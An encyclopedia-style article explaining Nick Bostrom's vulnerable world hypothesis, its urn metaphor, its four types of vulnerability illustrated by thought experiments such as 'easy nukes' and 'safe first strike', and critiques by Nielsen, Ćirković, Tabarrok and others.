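# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the semi-anarchic default condition

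## The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first gains far stronger powers of policing and global governance than it has ever had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated it as a working paper in 2018 and published it as a journal article in 2019. He calls the present state of the world, in which both powers are weak, the semi-anarchic default condition. The hypothesis concerns technology in general, and Bostrom's examples include nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, greenhouse gases and artificial intelligence. He meant it to inform how people weigh proposals for mass surveillance or a more unified world order.

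### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. People have drawn a great many, mostly white (beneficial) and some in shades of gray (moderately harmful, or good and bad at once). Bostrom judges the total effect on humanity to be overwhelmingly positive so far: the population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. (He finds the effect on animals harder to assess, because of factory farming.)

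A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody seems to have invented one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If someone did, people would have no way to un-invent it.

The words "that invents it" exclude cases in which a technology devastated a society other than the one that invented it. European inventions in seafaring and warfare ruined indigenous societies in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the better technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to drive the Neanderthals and Denisovans extinct. The closest examples of self-destruction that Bostrom finds are local. According to the geographer Jared Diamond, the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse.

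Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor is crude and refines it in several ways. Researchers often have some idea of what they are about to find, so he imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their color. Elastic bands join some of the balls, because one discovery can bring others with it. The urn is long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. A crowd of prospectors, rather than a single hand, reaches in for gold, glory and citations. The crowd matters most for the argument, because it means that no single person can stop the drawing. The metaphor still doesn't show that a ball already drawn can lighten the color of those still inside, as when better vaccines make a future pathogen less dangerous. Bostrom accounts for this elsewhere, when he describes how a vulnerability can close.

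### The statement, clause by clause

Bostrom's loose version of the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. His exact version is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom uses "technological development" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies and even memes, so a black ball could in principle be a doctrine or a way of organizing people. The hypothesis does not cover natural hazards, such as a meteor on course for Earth. It also would not apply if invention stopped completely, though Bostrom regards such a halt as unrealistic and as a catastrophe in its own right.

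The prediction has no date. It also refers to a set of capabilities, where the urn metaphor has a single ball, so it covers several inventions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. "Extremely likely" has no number or time span attached. If the world's nuclear arsenals carried a 1 percent chance each year of a war big enough to count as devastation, the chance of at least one such war would be about 63 percent over a century and about 95 percent over three centuries. With no time limit, nuclear weapons would then already be a black ball. Bostrom calls them gray, so he presumably has a much shorter span in mind; in one of his examples, where a small team can make a pathogen that kills billions, he expects destruction "within a few years". The hypothesis is most distinctive on that reading, as a claim about technologies that leave little time to respond.

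Because of the exception, the hypothesis's prediction holds only while the world stays largely as it is, so it is not a prophecy.

### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom defines this condition by three features: limited capacity for preventive policing, limited capacity for global governance, and diverse motivations.

Preventive policing is a state's capacity to stop people before they commit a grave crime. Ordinary policing works largely after the fact, and for most purposes the threat of arrest is enough. But a state meets Bostrom's standard only if real-time surveillance and interception make it "virtually impossible" for any individual or small group on its territory to carry out an illegal act, particularly one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose. A state could therefore fail to enforce its drug laws or tax code and still meet the standard, provided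 that it stopped every attempt at mass murder. Bostrom says his argument supports only this kind of policing power, not a general tightening of social control. In a country of 50 million, almost half a million people could be indifferent to the act or in favor of it, and the police would have to stop every one of them who tried. No state comes near this today. Even in the best-run countries, people still commit murder and rape, which nearly everyone condemns.

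By limited global governance, Bostrom means that the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states or to protect global commons such as the atmosphere. In a coordination problem, each actor's own incentives lead to an outcome that all of them would prefer to avoid. For example, two rivals may each arm out of fear of the other and end up poorer and less safe. States do solve some of these problems by treaty, but Bostrom argues that they cannot do so reliably, especially where vital national security interests are at stake and a state has most to gain by refusing to sign or by cheating. *How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, describes the alternative as a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making entity. This could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon, or a very robust system of cooperation between states. A system of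 cooperation is one entity only in a very loose sense, but under any of these arrangements a state could not easily defect on the gravest matters and get away with it.

"Diverse motivations" means that the world has many actors, both people and states, with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many act substantially out of self-interest, seeking money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A few belong to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, those who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". People belong to this group because of what they would do, whatever their reasons, which Bostrom says can include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. Some may have no wish to end civilization, but if one person can destroy one city, a few hundred such people acting separately can bring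 civilization down. Bostrom calls for prevention because punishment will not deter all of them.

Motives are a fact about people, while the other two features, policing and global governance, are matters of institutions. In principle, a world could leave the default condition by changing what people want. Bostrom thinks this would help only at the margins, so in practice exiting the condition means building up policing, global governance, or both. How much of each depends on the danger. He sorts the possible dangers into four types, according to whether they come from easy destruction, bad incentives for a few powerful actors, bad incentives for very many weak ones, or bad luck.

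The scientist Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that Bostrom defines a type of civilization mostly by what it lacks. He adds that "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning for life-forms very unlike humans. This is a problem for a general law about civilizations, but it matters little for a claim about ours.

Scholars of international relations call the world of states anarchic because no government stands above them. Bostrom's use of the term differs in that he treats anarchy as a matter of degree, hence "semi-anarchic", and tries to stay neutral between the schools that dispute how much it explains. More importantly, he looks for missing control within states ("at the bottom") as well as among them ("at the top"). States cannot fully govern their people, which could become disastrous if individuals gained much greater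 powers of destruction. A world government that policed its citizens no better than today's democracies do would therefore end anarchy in the international sense but leave much of the semi-anarchic default condition in place. If every state were a perfectly efficient police state but they remained rivals, control would be missing only at the top.

### What counts as devastation

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or as a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. At the present population, 15 percent is about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold also far exceeds the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered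 within a few years.

Bostrom sets the bar below extinction because he is asking whether staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. A catastrophe well short of extinction could be bad enough. He supposes that even people deeply suspicious of government surveillance would accept a large increase in it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions, and that people who value national sovereignty might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. He offers no evidence about what people would actually choose. He gives the variant with the higher bar a separate name, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis. On that variant, the default outcome at some level of technology is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its future.

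Setting the threshold at the death of 15 percent of humanity rather than extinction makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, since more technologies could cause that many deaths. It also weakens the conclusions that follow from the hypothesis. A civilization might recover from losing 15 percent of its people but might never recover from a world despotism that controls its citizens perfectly. Someone who fears the despotism more could therefore accept the whole hypothesis and still reject the proposed remedy. That position would be much harder to defend if the threshold were extinction.

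Bostrom also notes a smaller drawback. He thinks technology plausibly poses a greater risk than nature does, but concedes that this is less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe.

### How vulnerabilities open and close

A world becomes vulnerable when someone makes a discovery that puts devastation within reach. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. That world is in danger from the day someone discovers the method, whether or not anyone has used it.

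The period of vulnerability can end in two ways. Protective technology may become good and cheap enough to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or the world may regress technologically until nobody can produce them. Regress is unreliable because weapons made earlier may outlast the ability to make new ones. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable, and Bostrom suspects that adequate protection against nuclear explosions may be impossible.

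A world can also be safe through what Bostrom calls stabilization, in which the vulnerability remains but policing or governance has changed enough to prevent catastrophe. Temporary safeguards might be enough if a defense will arrive in ten years, but a permanent vulnerability requires permanent safeguards, because the dangerous knowledge would still exist if they failed.

### What Bostrom leaves open

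Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. A reader who gave the hypothesis a 20 percent chance of being true could agree with him.

The evidence for and against the hypothesis is thin. Humanity's clean record so far is some evidence against it, and survivorship bias can't explain that record away, because most people would survive devastation as Bostrom defines it. But the record covers only the balls already drawn, and experts can badly misjudge the next one. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis,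 but the bomb depended on physics that almost nobody had suspected a few decades earlier. The story is a good argument against confidence that no black ball exists, but it does little to show that one does.

Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because it could still be stabilized. Bostrom gives no final verdict on stronger surveillance or world governance. He calls the hypothesis a pro tanto reason in their favor, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, and says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He never states that probability. He presents the article's contribution as a set of concepts that bring neglected considerations into view.

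Nielsen approves of this restraint because a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He also proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He deliberately did not make it the exact negation of Bostrom's claim. If some future invention made devastation 60 percent likely, Bostrom's hypothesis could be false, but few people would call the world friendly. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two, and most of the practical disagreement probably lies there.

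### Precursors and publication

The worry is as old as the atomic bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell published his first known comment on the bomb, *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), in a Scottish socialist newspaper on 18 August 1945, less than two weeks after Hiroshima. In it he called for a "new political thinking". On 28 November he asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist, or "must such a society inevitably bring itself to destruction?" (Hansard, 1945). He expected atomic bombs to become far more destructive and far cheaper, and thought they might one day set off a still more violent explosion by fusing hydrogen. He told the Lords that either great wars would end or civilization would, leaving a few people in outlying districts who were too unscientific to make the weapons.

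Russell put no faith in "paper prohibitions", because a state that was really thinking of war would lose more by obeying them than by breaking them. He wanted atomic energy to be held only by an international body strong enough to fight a great power. His argument has the same structure as Bostrom's, in which continued scientific progress leads to destruction by default and only an unprecedented form of governance prevents it. But Russell considered only states, so his argument covers the international half of the semi-anarchic default condition and leaves out individuals who might one day do as much damage as a state.

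Viscount Maugham, who spoke next, doubted that anyone could guard against all possible future inventions. He said governments could deal only with secrets they knew existed. Bostrom's demand for a general capacity to survive black balls, in place before anyone knows what they are, directly conflicts with that position.

Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describe Russell's speech as arguably an early expression of the hypothesis. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, they say such early warnings dealt only with nuclear war because nuclear weapons were then the only known technology that could cause an existential catastrophe. Others later stated the idea more generally. Nielsen opens his notes with a 1978 passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan considered whether technical civilizations always destroy themselves, which would explain why no extraterrestrials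 have turned up. Sagan thought it was too early to despair about this. Nielsen thinks many authors had discussed the idea, but that Bostrom was the first, to his knowledge, to analyze it in depth.

Xiaohu Zhu translated version 3.15 of Bostrom's 2018 working paper into Chinese as *弱势世界假设* (2018). The final article appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019. Shortly before, in *How civilization could destroy itself*, an interview with Chris Anderson of TED, Bostrom presented the hypothesis as an attempt to think about a "structural feature of the current human condition".

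In February 2021, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe published a shorter version of the argument for general readers in the online magazine *Aeon*. They left out the numerical threshold for devastation and the three-part definition of the default condition. They also defined a black ball as a technology that "invariably" destroys its inventors, dropping the words "or by default". Taken literally, this definition would mean that the stabilizing measures they discuss for most of the essay could not work.

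## Thought experiments on four types of vulnerability

Nobody seems to have drawn a black ball yet, so Bostrom invents examples. He usually takes a real technology, changes a fact or two about nature, and works out what people would probably do next. He builds one main scenario for each of his four types of vulnerability.

### Easy nukes

On the morning of 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Lord Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time. Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if there had been a much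 easier way to release the atom's energy, such as sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would see that he had to keep the method secret. Other physicists were bound to have the same idea, so he would have to persuade them to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he gave them a reason, but giving the reason would spread the secret. Meanwhile physics would go on advancing until any inventive science student could work the method out.

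Suppose he goes to the government, as the real Szilard did with Einstein's help. The real American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. In Bostrom's imagined history, it instead tries to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The president could not explain the ban publicly without revealing the secret, so it would meet heavy legal and political opposition, but Bostrom supposes that it passes anyway. Universities close their physics departments. Groups of expelled students and lecturers speculate about what the danger might be. Some guess right, and some of those tell colleagues to show off their knowledge. An opponent of the ban publishes the method on principle. Government employees let details slip, spies take them abroad, and scientists in other countries discover the method independently.

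When people can each act alone, the chance that at least one will act approaches certainty as their number grows. If 100 physicists know the secret and each has a 2 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will publish it is 87 percent.

The government could try to remove the materials instead. It could not eliminate metal. It could stop glass production and seize window panes and batteries, but glass fragments would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects the political will for these measures to appear only after nuclear explosions in a few cities. Harsh punishment would not stop everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

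In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, society ends up abandoning its cities and giving up glass and electricity. Police raid private homes, pay informants and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put a bomb together even from scrap, and the danger returns whenever people relearn how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

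The argument about secrecy is the strongest part of the story, because a single leak would be enough and Bostrom lists half a dozen ways one could happen. What happens after the leak is more speculative, because it depends on how many people would use the weapon, which the story doesn't establish.

### The trade-off between ease and destructiveness

Easy nukes is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still create this vulnerability, because it takes fewer attacks to reach devastation.

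If anyone could build a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would have a Type-1 vulnerability. A single person still could not easily devastate civilization, since that would mean building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. Devastation would take a few hundred separate attackers, and Bostrom thinks there would be that many. Among billions of people, a small fraction will do almost any reckless or self-defeating thing, especially after someone else has done it and the news has spread.

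In his "moderately easy nukes" case, a team of five semi-skilled people has to work for a whole year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, which is weaker than the Hiroshima bomb. Bostrom thinks this might not quite be a Type-1 vulnerability, because most cities would probably escape, although a rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous. A rough calculation supports him. If each such bomb killed 50,000 people, it would take about 24,000 of them to kill 15 percent of humanity, and making them would take 120,000 person-years of work by people willing to commit mass murder. (The world might reach the economic threshold for devastation much sooner, because losing a few hundred major cities could halve its output.)

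In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team does the same year of work but produces a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. One successful team is now enough to destroy civilization, which Bostrom expects to happen within a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Two organizations are little evidence for a forecast of a few years. The number of such people and groups is an empirical question, and the conclusion depends on it less as the harm from one attack increases.

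### Safe first strike

The next scenario assumes that only large, technologically advanced states can make nuclear weapons, so lone attackers are not a problem. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986. Many nuclear strategists think the standoff became stable in the mid-1960s, when both sides had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Missile submarines contributed most to this capability, because an attacker had almost no chance of finding and sinking them all at once.

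Bostrom removes this stability by supposing that submarines are easy to track, that a nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons at a much greater distance than in reality, and that missile launches are so hard to detect that neither side can fire back before the other's missiles land. The side that strikes first then survives more or less intact and the other side perishes. In a crisis, each government may attack only because it fears that the other is about to.

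The obvious military responses don't work well. A state could build enough hardened silos for some to survive an attack, but an arsenal that large could also carry out a disarming strike, which would frighten the rival even more. Keeping armed bombers in the air at all times, as the United States briefly did, is very expensive and makes accidental or unauthorized attacks more likely. A government that shows restraint alone leaves itself exposed. Even perfect domestic policing wouldn't help, because the danger comes from the governments themselves. The remaining option is a treaty, but each side would have to trust the other not to hide weapons when a hidden force could be decisive.

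Fear matters so much here because both sides would rather have peace than strike first. Suppose a government values peace at 1, striking first at 0.6 and suffering a first strike at 0. It does better by waiting as long as it puts the chance of an enemy attack below 40 percent. How dangerous the weapons are could therefore depend on how much the two sides trust each other, and Bostrom agrees that the scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He also describes a variant in which a state gains by attacking, for instance because new manufacturing or energy technology has made natural resources far more valuable. A state might then attack a rival it didn't fear, so mutual trust would no longer be enough to prevent war.

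Bostrom defines a Type-2a vulnerability as a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. Unlike his definition of Type-1, this one does not require devastation to be extremely likely. The Cold War arguably met the definition before the mid-1960s, when American war plans leaned much more toward a preemptive strike on the Soviet arsenal in any crisis than they did later, but no nuclear war followed. Finding a Type-2a vulnerability therefore wouldn't by itself show that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

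The scenario is also closer to reality than easy nukes. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that, for a time, the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. Citing the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, he adds that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones now threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals.

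### Worse global warming

No single person, company or country can devastate civilization by burning fuel. Bostrom cites forecasts from 2014 that, without significant action, the world would warm by 3 to 4.5°C between 2000 and 2100. He then imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the rise would be 15 or 20°C. The problem could be worse still if fossil fuels were cheaper and more plentiful, if clean energy were harder to develop, or if the damage were almost invisible until temperatures suddenly shot up. He adds that the threat may be truly civilizational only if geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, also doesn't work.

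One person who stops driving achieves almost nothing. An appeal to conscience would have to overcome a small temptation felt by billions of people. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some share of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half of them. He bases this partly on how little most people give to global charity, though he admits that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. Surveillance would let each state enforce its own emissions rules perfectly, but enough states would still have to agree to adopt them.

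This is a Type-2b vulnerability, in which a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In the safe first strike scenario, a single state can do all the damage. Both scenarios depend on ordinary motives, such as fear, money and convenience, being common among the actors involved. A handful of nuclear states would be no great worry if only one in a million actors able to launch a first strike would do so, and the climate would be safe if only a few people drove cars or cut down trees. Type-1 vulnerabilities are dangerous because so many people could blow up a city, even though almost nobody wants to.

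### Castle Bravo and surprising strangelets

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, realized that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen, and it did not happen in the first nuclear test in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues still recommended further work in a 1946 report, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

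In 1954 American scientists got a different calculation badly wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo test of an early hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15, about a thousand times the Hiroshima explosion. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more energy. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

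Bostrom then imagines a scenario, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which an explosion really could ignite the atmosphere and the scientists could overlook this as easily as they overlooked lithium-7. In that case, the 1945 test would have ended all life on Earth. This seems like a pure accident, since nobody in the scenario wants to destroy anything.

But he then asks what the project's leaders would have done if careful calculations had shown a 1 percent chance of ignition and settling the question would have taken another ten years. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not, and they might have decided that the test was worth the risk. If ignition had followed, the rivalry would have been partly to blame. This would be a Type-2a vulnerability in which the harm is a matter of chance, with a few governments imposing a risk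 externality on everyone else. Bostrom suggests that a race to build machine superintelligence could have the same structure.

He therefore requires a Type-0 vulnerability to result from bad luck rather than failed coordination. A technology carries a hidden risk, and the key actors would choose to use it even if adequately coordinated, because they would wrongly believe that its benefits outweighed its harms. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a modern high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analyzed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom thinks the greater danger is a hidden flaw in the analysis. If physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that their argument is flawed and a 1 percent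 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure.

Bostrom notes that even this example may involve some coordination failure, because science funders may care more about satisfying curiosity than taxpayers do, and nations compete for prestige in physics.

More caution would help only if less cautious actors did not go ahead after the first one held back, and risk assessment would help only if somebody acted on it. Type-0 vulnerabilities also fit the hypothesis awkwardly, because by definition even well-coordinated actors would go ahead. A world that had left the semi-anarchic default condition could therefore destroy itself in the same way. Better governance would prevent the disaster only if it also made people more careful or better at finding hidden risks, and Bostrom concedes that leaders with strong surveillance powers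 might be either more or less prone to such foolish decisions.

### What imagined cases can establish

The four scenarios show that civilization could destroy itself through very different mechanisms, and that no single remedy suits them all. They provide little evidence of how likely each one is, because Bostrom chose the facts that make it deadly.

Changing one fact about nature in a thought experiment can also have consequences that it leaves out, as Bostrom admits about worse global warming. If Earth's climate had been that sensitive to carbon dioxide, the much higher levels of the distant past would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life, and human civilization would probably never have existed. He offers a less far-fetched version in which the warming comes from a compound that is rare in nature, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. These are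 very potent greenhouse gases, and industry might have found uses for them on a far greater scale.

Some people object that if nuclear explosions were as easy as in the easy nukes scenario, one would have happened by accident long ago and we wouldn't be here. Nielsen compares this to an argument about Ice-9, a fictional form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. If Ice-9 were possible, the argument goes, it would have formed by chance by now. He replies that water molecules have so many possible arrangements that only a tiny fraction of them could have arisen by chance in billions of years, whereas someone who understood water deeply could search for the dangerous ones directly. He doesn't think such a substance is likely, but he argues that dangerous inventions usually come from understanding rather than accident, so the fact that none has arisen by chance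 is weak evidence about what scientists might find. It is stronger evidence against simple recipes, since metal, glass and electric currents have come together countless times without an explosion.

Nielsen also tries to build a vulnerable world without changing the laws of physics. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns so hot that it can break carbon dioxide down and use the oxygen. Someone who produced a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread from grain to grain across the planet. The idea would seem absurd until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, after which anyone could do it.

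He says that he has made only a few basic checks and has not done the detailed calculations. It is also hard to see how the inhabitants could have learned to work metal or make sparks without discovering fire on the way. Still, the example is better than easy nukes in one respect, because it relies on known chemistry. If detailed calculations support the example, a planet can be vulnerable for a very long time without anyone on it suspecting.

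Nielsen says that for most of his life he implicitly believed the Friendly World Hypothesis, his optimistic counterpart to Bostrom's claim. He says it made sense while people lacked the means to do even medium-scale damage, but he thinks the science of the last hundred years gives good reason to doubt it. He also thinks many technology enthusiasts accept it without argument.

The two hypotheses could both be true, because Nielsen's is about the end of civilization and Bostrom's has a much lower threshold of harm. A technology that reliably killed a fifth of the world's people and then did no more harm would fit both.

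Nielsen doubts that either hypothesis can be tested in the usual way. An invention that wiped everyone out would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that the outcome had been near-inevitable. The danger of an invention also depends on what surrounds it. Fire is less dangerous in a town with fire engines and building codes, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. Without tests, people rely on intuition, which he thinks depends heavily on training. Physicists and biologists have seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists mostly have not. He also warns that some of the strongest believers in catastrophic risk from AI take their intuitions from science fiction, where a good story need not be true. The same caution applies to intuitions drawn from thought experiments about glass and batteries.

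The closest real examples of a black ball may come from biology. Bostrom suggests treating evolutionary adaptations as inventions. Some researchers think that specialization, inbred social life in spiders, or self-fertilization in flowering plants can be advantageous at first and lead to extinction later. If they are right, evolution can produce something like a black ball. Human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead, and much of the dispute about the urn concerns how far.

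### Whether invention resembles drawing from an urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats technological evolution as essentially random, limited only by the laws of nature and existing technology. He argues that the urn may suit a thought experiment but is a very crude model of how people actually develop technology. Engineers develop, test and optimize in steps that they can explain, and each step usually builds on established technology. A broken car looks hopeless to a driver who knows nothing about engines, but a good mechanic has a mental map of what the parts do and which tend to fail. Ćirković thinks people could draw a similar map of possible technologies, use it to identify the black balls, and avoid developing them.

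He also argues from this that Bostrom has built a kind of anarchy into his picture of invention and then concluded that anarchy is dangerous. The hypothesis starts from the condition that "technological development continues", which he calls ambiguous because development could continue in many directions and under more or less control. If people could steer research, they might prevent dangerous inventions rather than have to police them.

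Bostrom's own changes to the metaphor answer part of this. He says that slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones makes no sense as a policy if the color of every ball comes as a complete surprise, so his refined urn has textured balls, which allow some foresight. He also names lines of research to avoid, including bioweapons and the use of lasers to enrich uranium. The article's opening summary of policy implications begins with technology policy, so Ćirković is wrong to claim that Bostrom mentions it only once, in the passage about luck.

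The remaining disagreement is about how much people can foresee, and Szilard's story counts against Ćirković on this point. In 1933, Rutherford perhaps understood nuclear physics better than anyone in the world, yet he misjudged the prospects for useful nuclear energy within hours of Szilard's idea. Ćirković himself says that technology is easier to map than highly abstract science, and the dangerous step in the easy nukes scenario is a discovery in basic physics.

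In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the working paper, one commenter complained that the urn metaphor makes disaster seem inevitable, because anyone who keeps drawing balls seems bound to draw the black one. The commenter granted that Bostrom doesn't say this but thought readers could easily conclude it. The commenter wanted the metaphor to show that drawing white balls can lighten the color of those still in the urn.

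Another commenter denied that there are black balls, arguing that every technology is gray because it arrives in a context that people already partly understand. As a parody, the commenter imagined an urn of literature that might contain a combination of words so powerful that readers would kill themselves or each other en masse. The parody counts against the idea that an invention could be deadly in every imaginable context, but Bostrom claims only that a black ball would be deadly by default, in the world as it is organized now. The parody is a bigger problem for his broad definition of technology, which allows ideologies and memes to be black balls, because he would have to accept that such a text is possible in principle.

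### Inferring what the urn contains

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that statistics cannot settle the hypothesis until someone draws a black ball or the urn is empty. The mathematics supports his argument.

*A Toy Model for Technological Existential Risk*, a post on the EA Forum, applies Laplace's law of succession, a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, to humanity's record so far. After *n* safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(*n* + 2), which is tiny if *n* is large. But the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If humanity makes as many inventions in the future as it has in the past, that chance is about one half, however many inventions there have been. As *m* grows without limit, the chance approaches 1. The post's author is quite uncertain about the model and its simplifying assumptions.

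This conclusion comes from the starting assumption. Laplace's law treats every proportion of black balls as equally likely beforehand, which gives zero probability to an urn with none. If someone instead starts with even odds between that assumption and an urn with no black balls, then after a thousand safe draws the probability that the urn has none is 99.9 percent. The same draws can therefore make a black ball almost certain to turn up eventually or almost certain not to exist, depending on a starting assumption that the draws can't justify.

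Both calculations also treat past draws as a fair sample of future ones. Bostrom's long, narrow urn makes this doubtful, because the balls near the top may differ from those further down. Tabarrok's own upper limit of about one black ball per 500 million white ones depends on the same doubtful assumption.

Unlimited time does not by itself make the hypothesis almost trivially true. Any constant risk eventually adds up to near-certainty, but the risk could fall over time. If the chance of devastation were 1 percent this century and halved in every century afterward, the total risk over all time would be only about 2 percent. Accumulated risk also does not satisfy Bostrom's wording on a natural reading. He says that civilization will at some point have capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, whereas a long series of small risks may end in devastation without any such point.

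Unlimited time does not guarantee that every ball will come out, either. Nielsen thinks that most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are too many possible arrangements of matter and information to search. The urn could then contain a black ball that no one ever draws, in which case Bostrom's loose version of the hypothesis would be true but his exact version might be false. The hypothesis is trivial only if one assumes both that the danger per invention never falls far and that people will go on inventing forever in the default condition, and neither assumption is obvious.

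Tabarrok's more constructive objection is that the risk depends on the order in which the balls are drawn. He supposes that every dangerous invention has at least one antidote in the urn. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could counter an engineered virus, and even easy nukes might matter less if people lived in blast-resistant buildings or very far apart. In his simplest case, the urn holds one black ball and one white ball, its antidote. If they are drawn one at a time, there is an even chance that the black ball comes first and causes disaster, a risk that drawing both at once removes. He concludes that many inventors working quickly are safer than a few working slowly.

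Tabarrok thinks antidotes are almost certain because white balls are so numerous, but very few white balls have anything to do with viruses or explosions. Bostrom explicitly leaves open that destruction could keep the advantage even when technology is as advanced as it can be. Readers of Tabarrok's essay also objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, while defenders need the vaccine everywhere. Tabarrok answered that an antidote, by his definition, is powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger even when both appear together. That definition makes his argument valid, but whether every black ball has such an antidote is still in dispute.

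### Collapse without a black ball

David Manheim (2020) argues in *The fragile world hypothesis* that civilization could collapse from the combined effects of white and gray balls, even if the urn contains no black ones. He replaces the urn with a robot that explores a landscape in search of rewards. The robot can keep to places where it has found rewards before or go further, and some unknown places may contain fatal traps, which correspond to black balls. But the robot may also dig so much that the ground gives way, although no single hole was dangerous.

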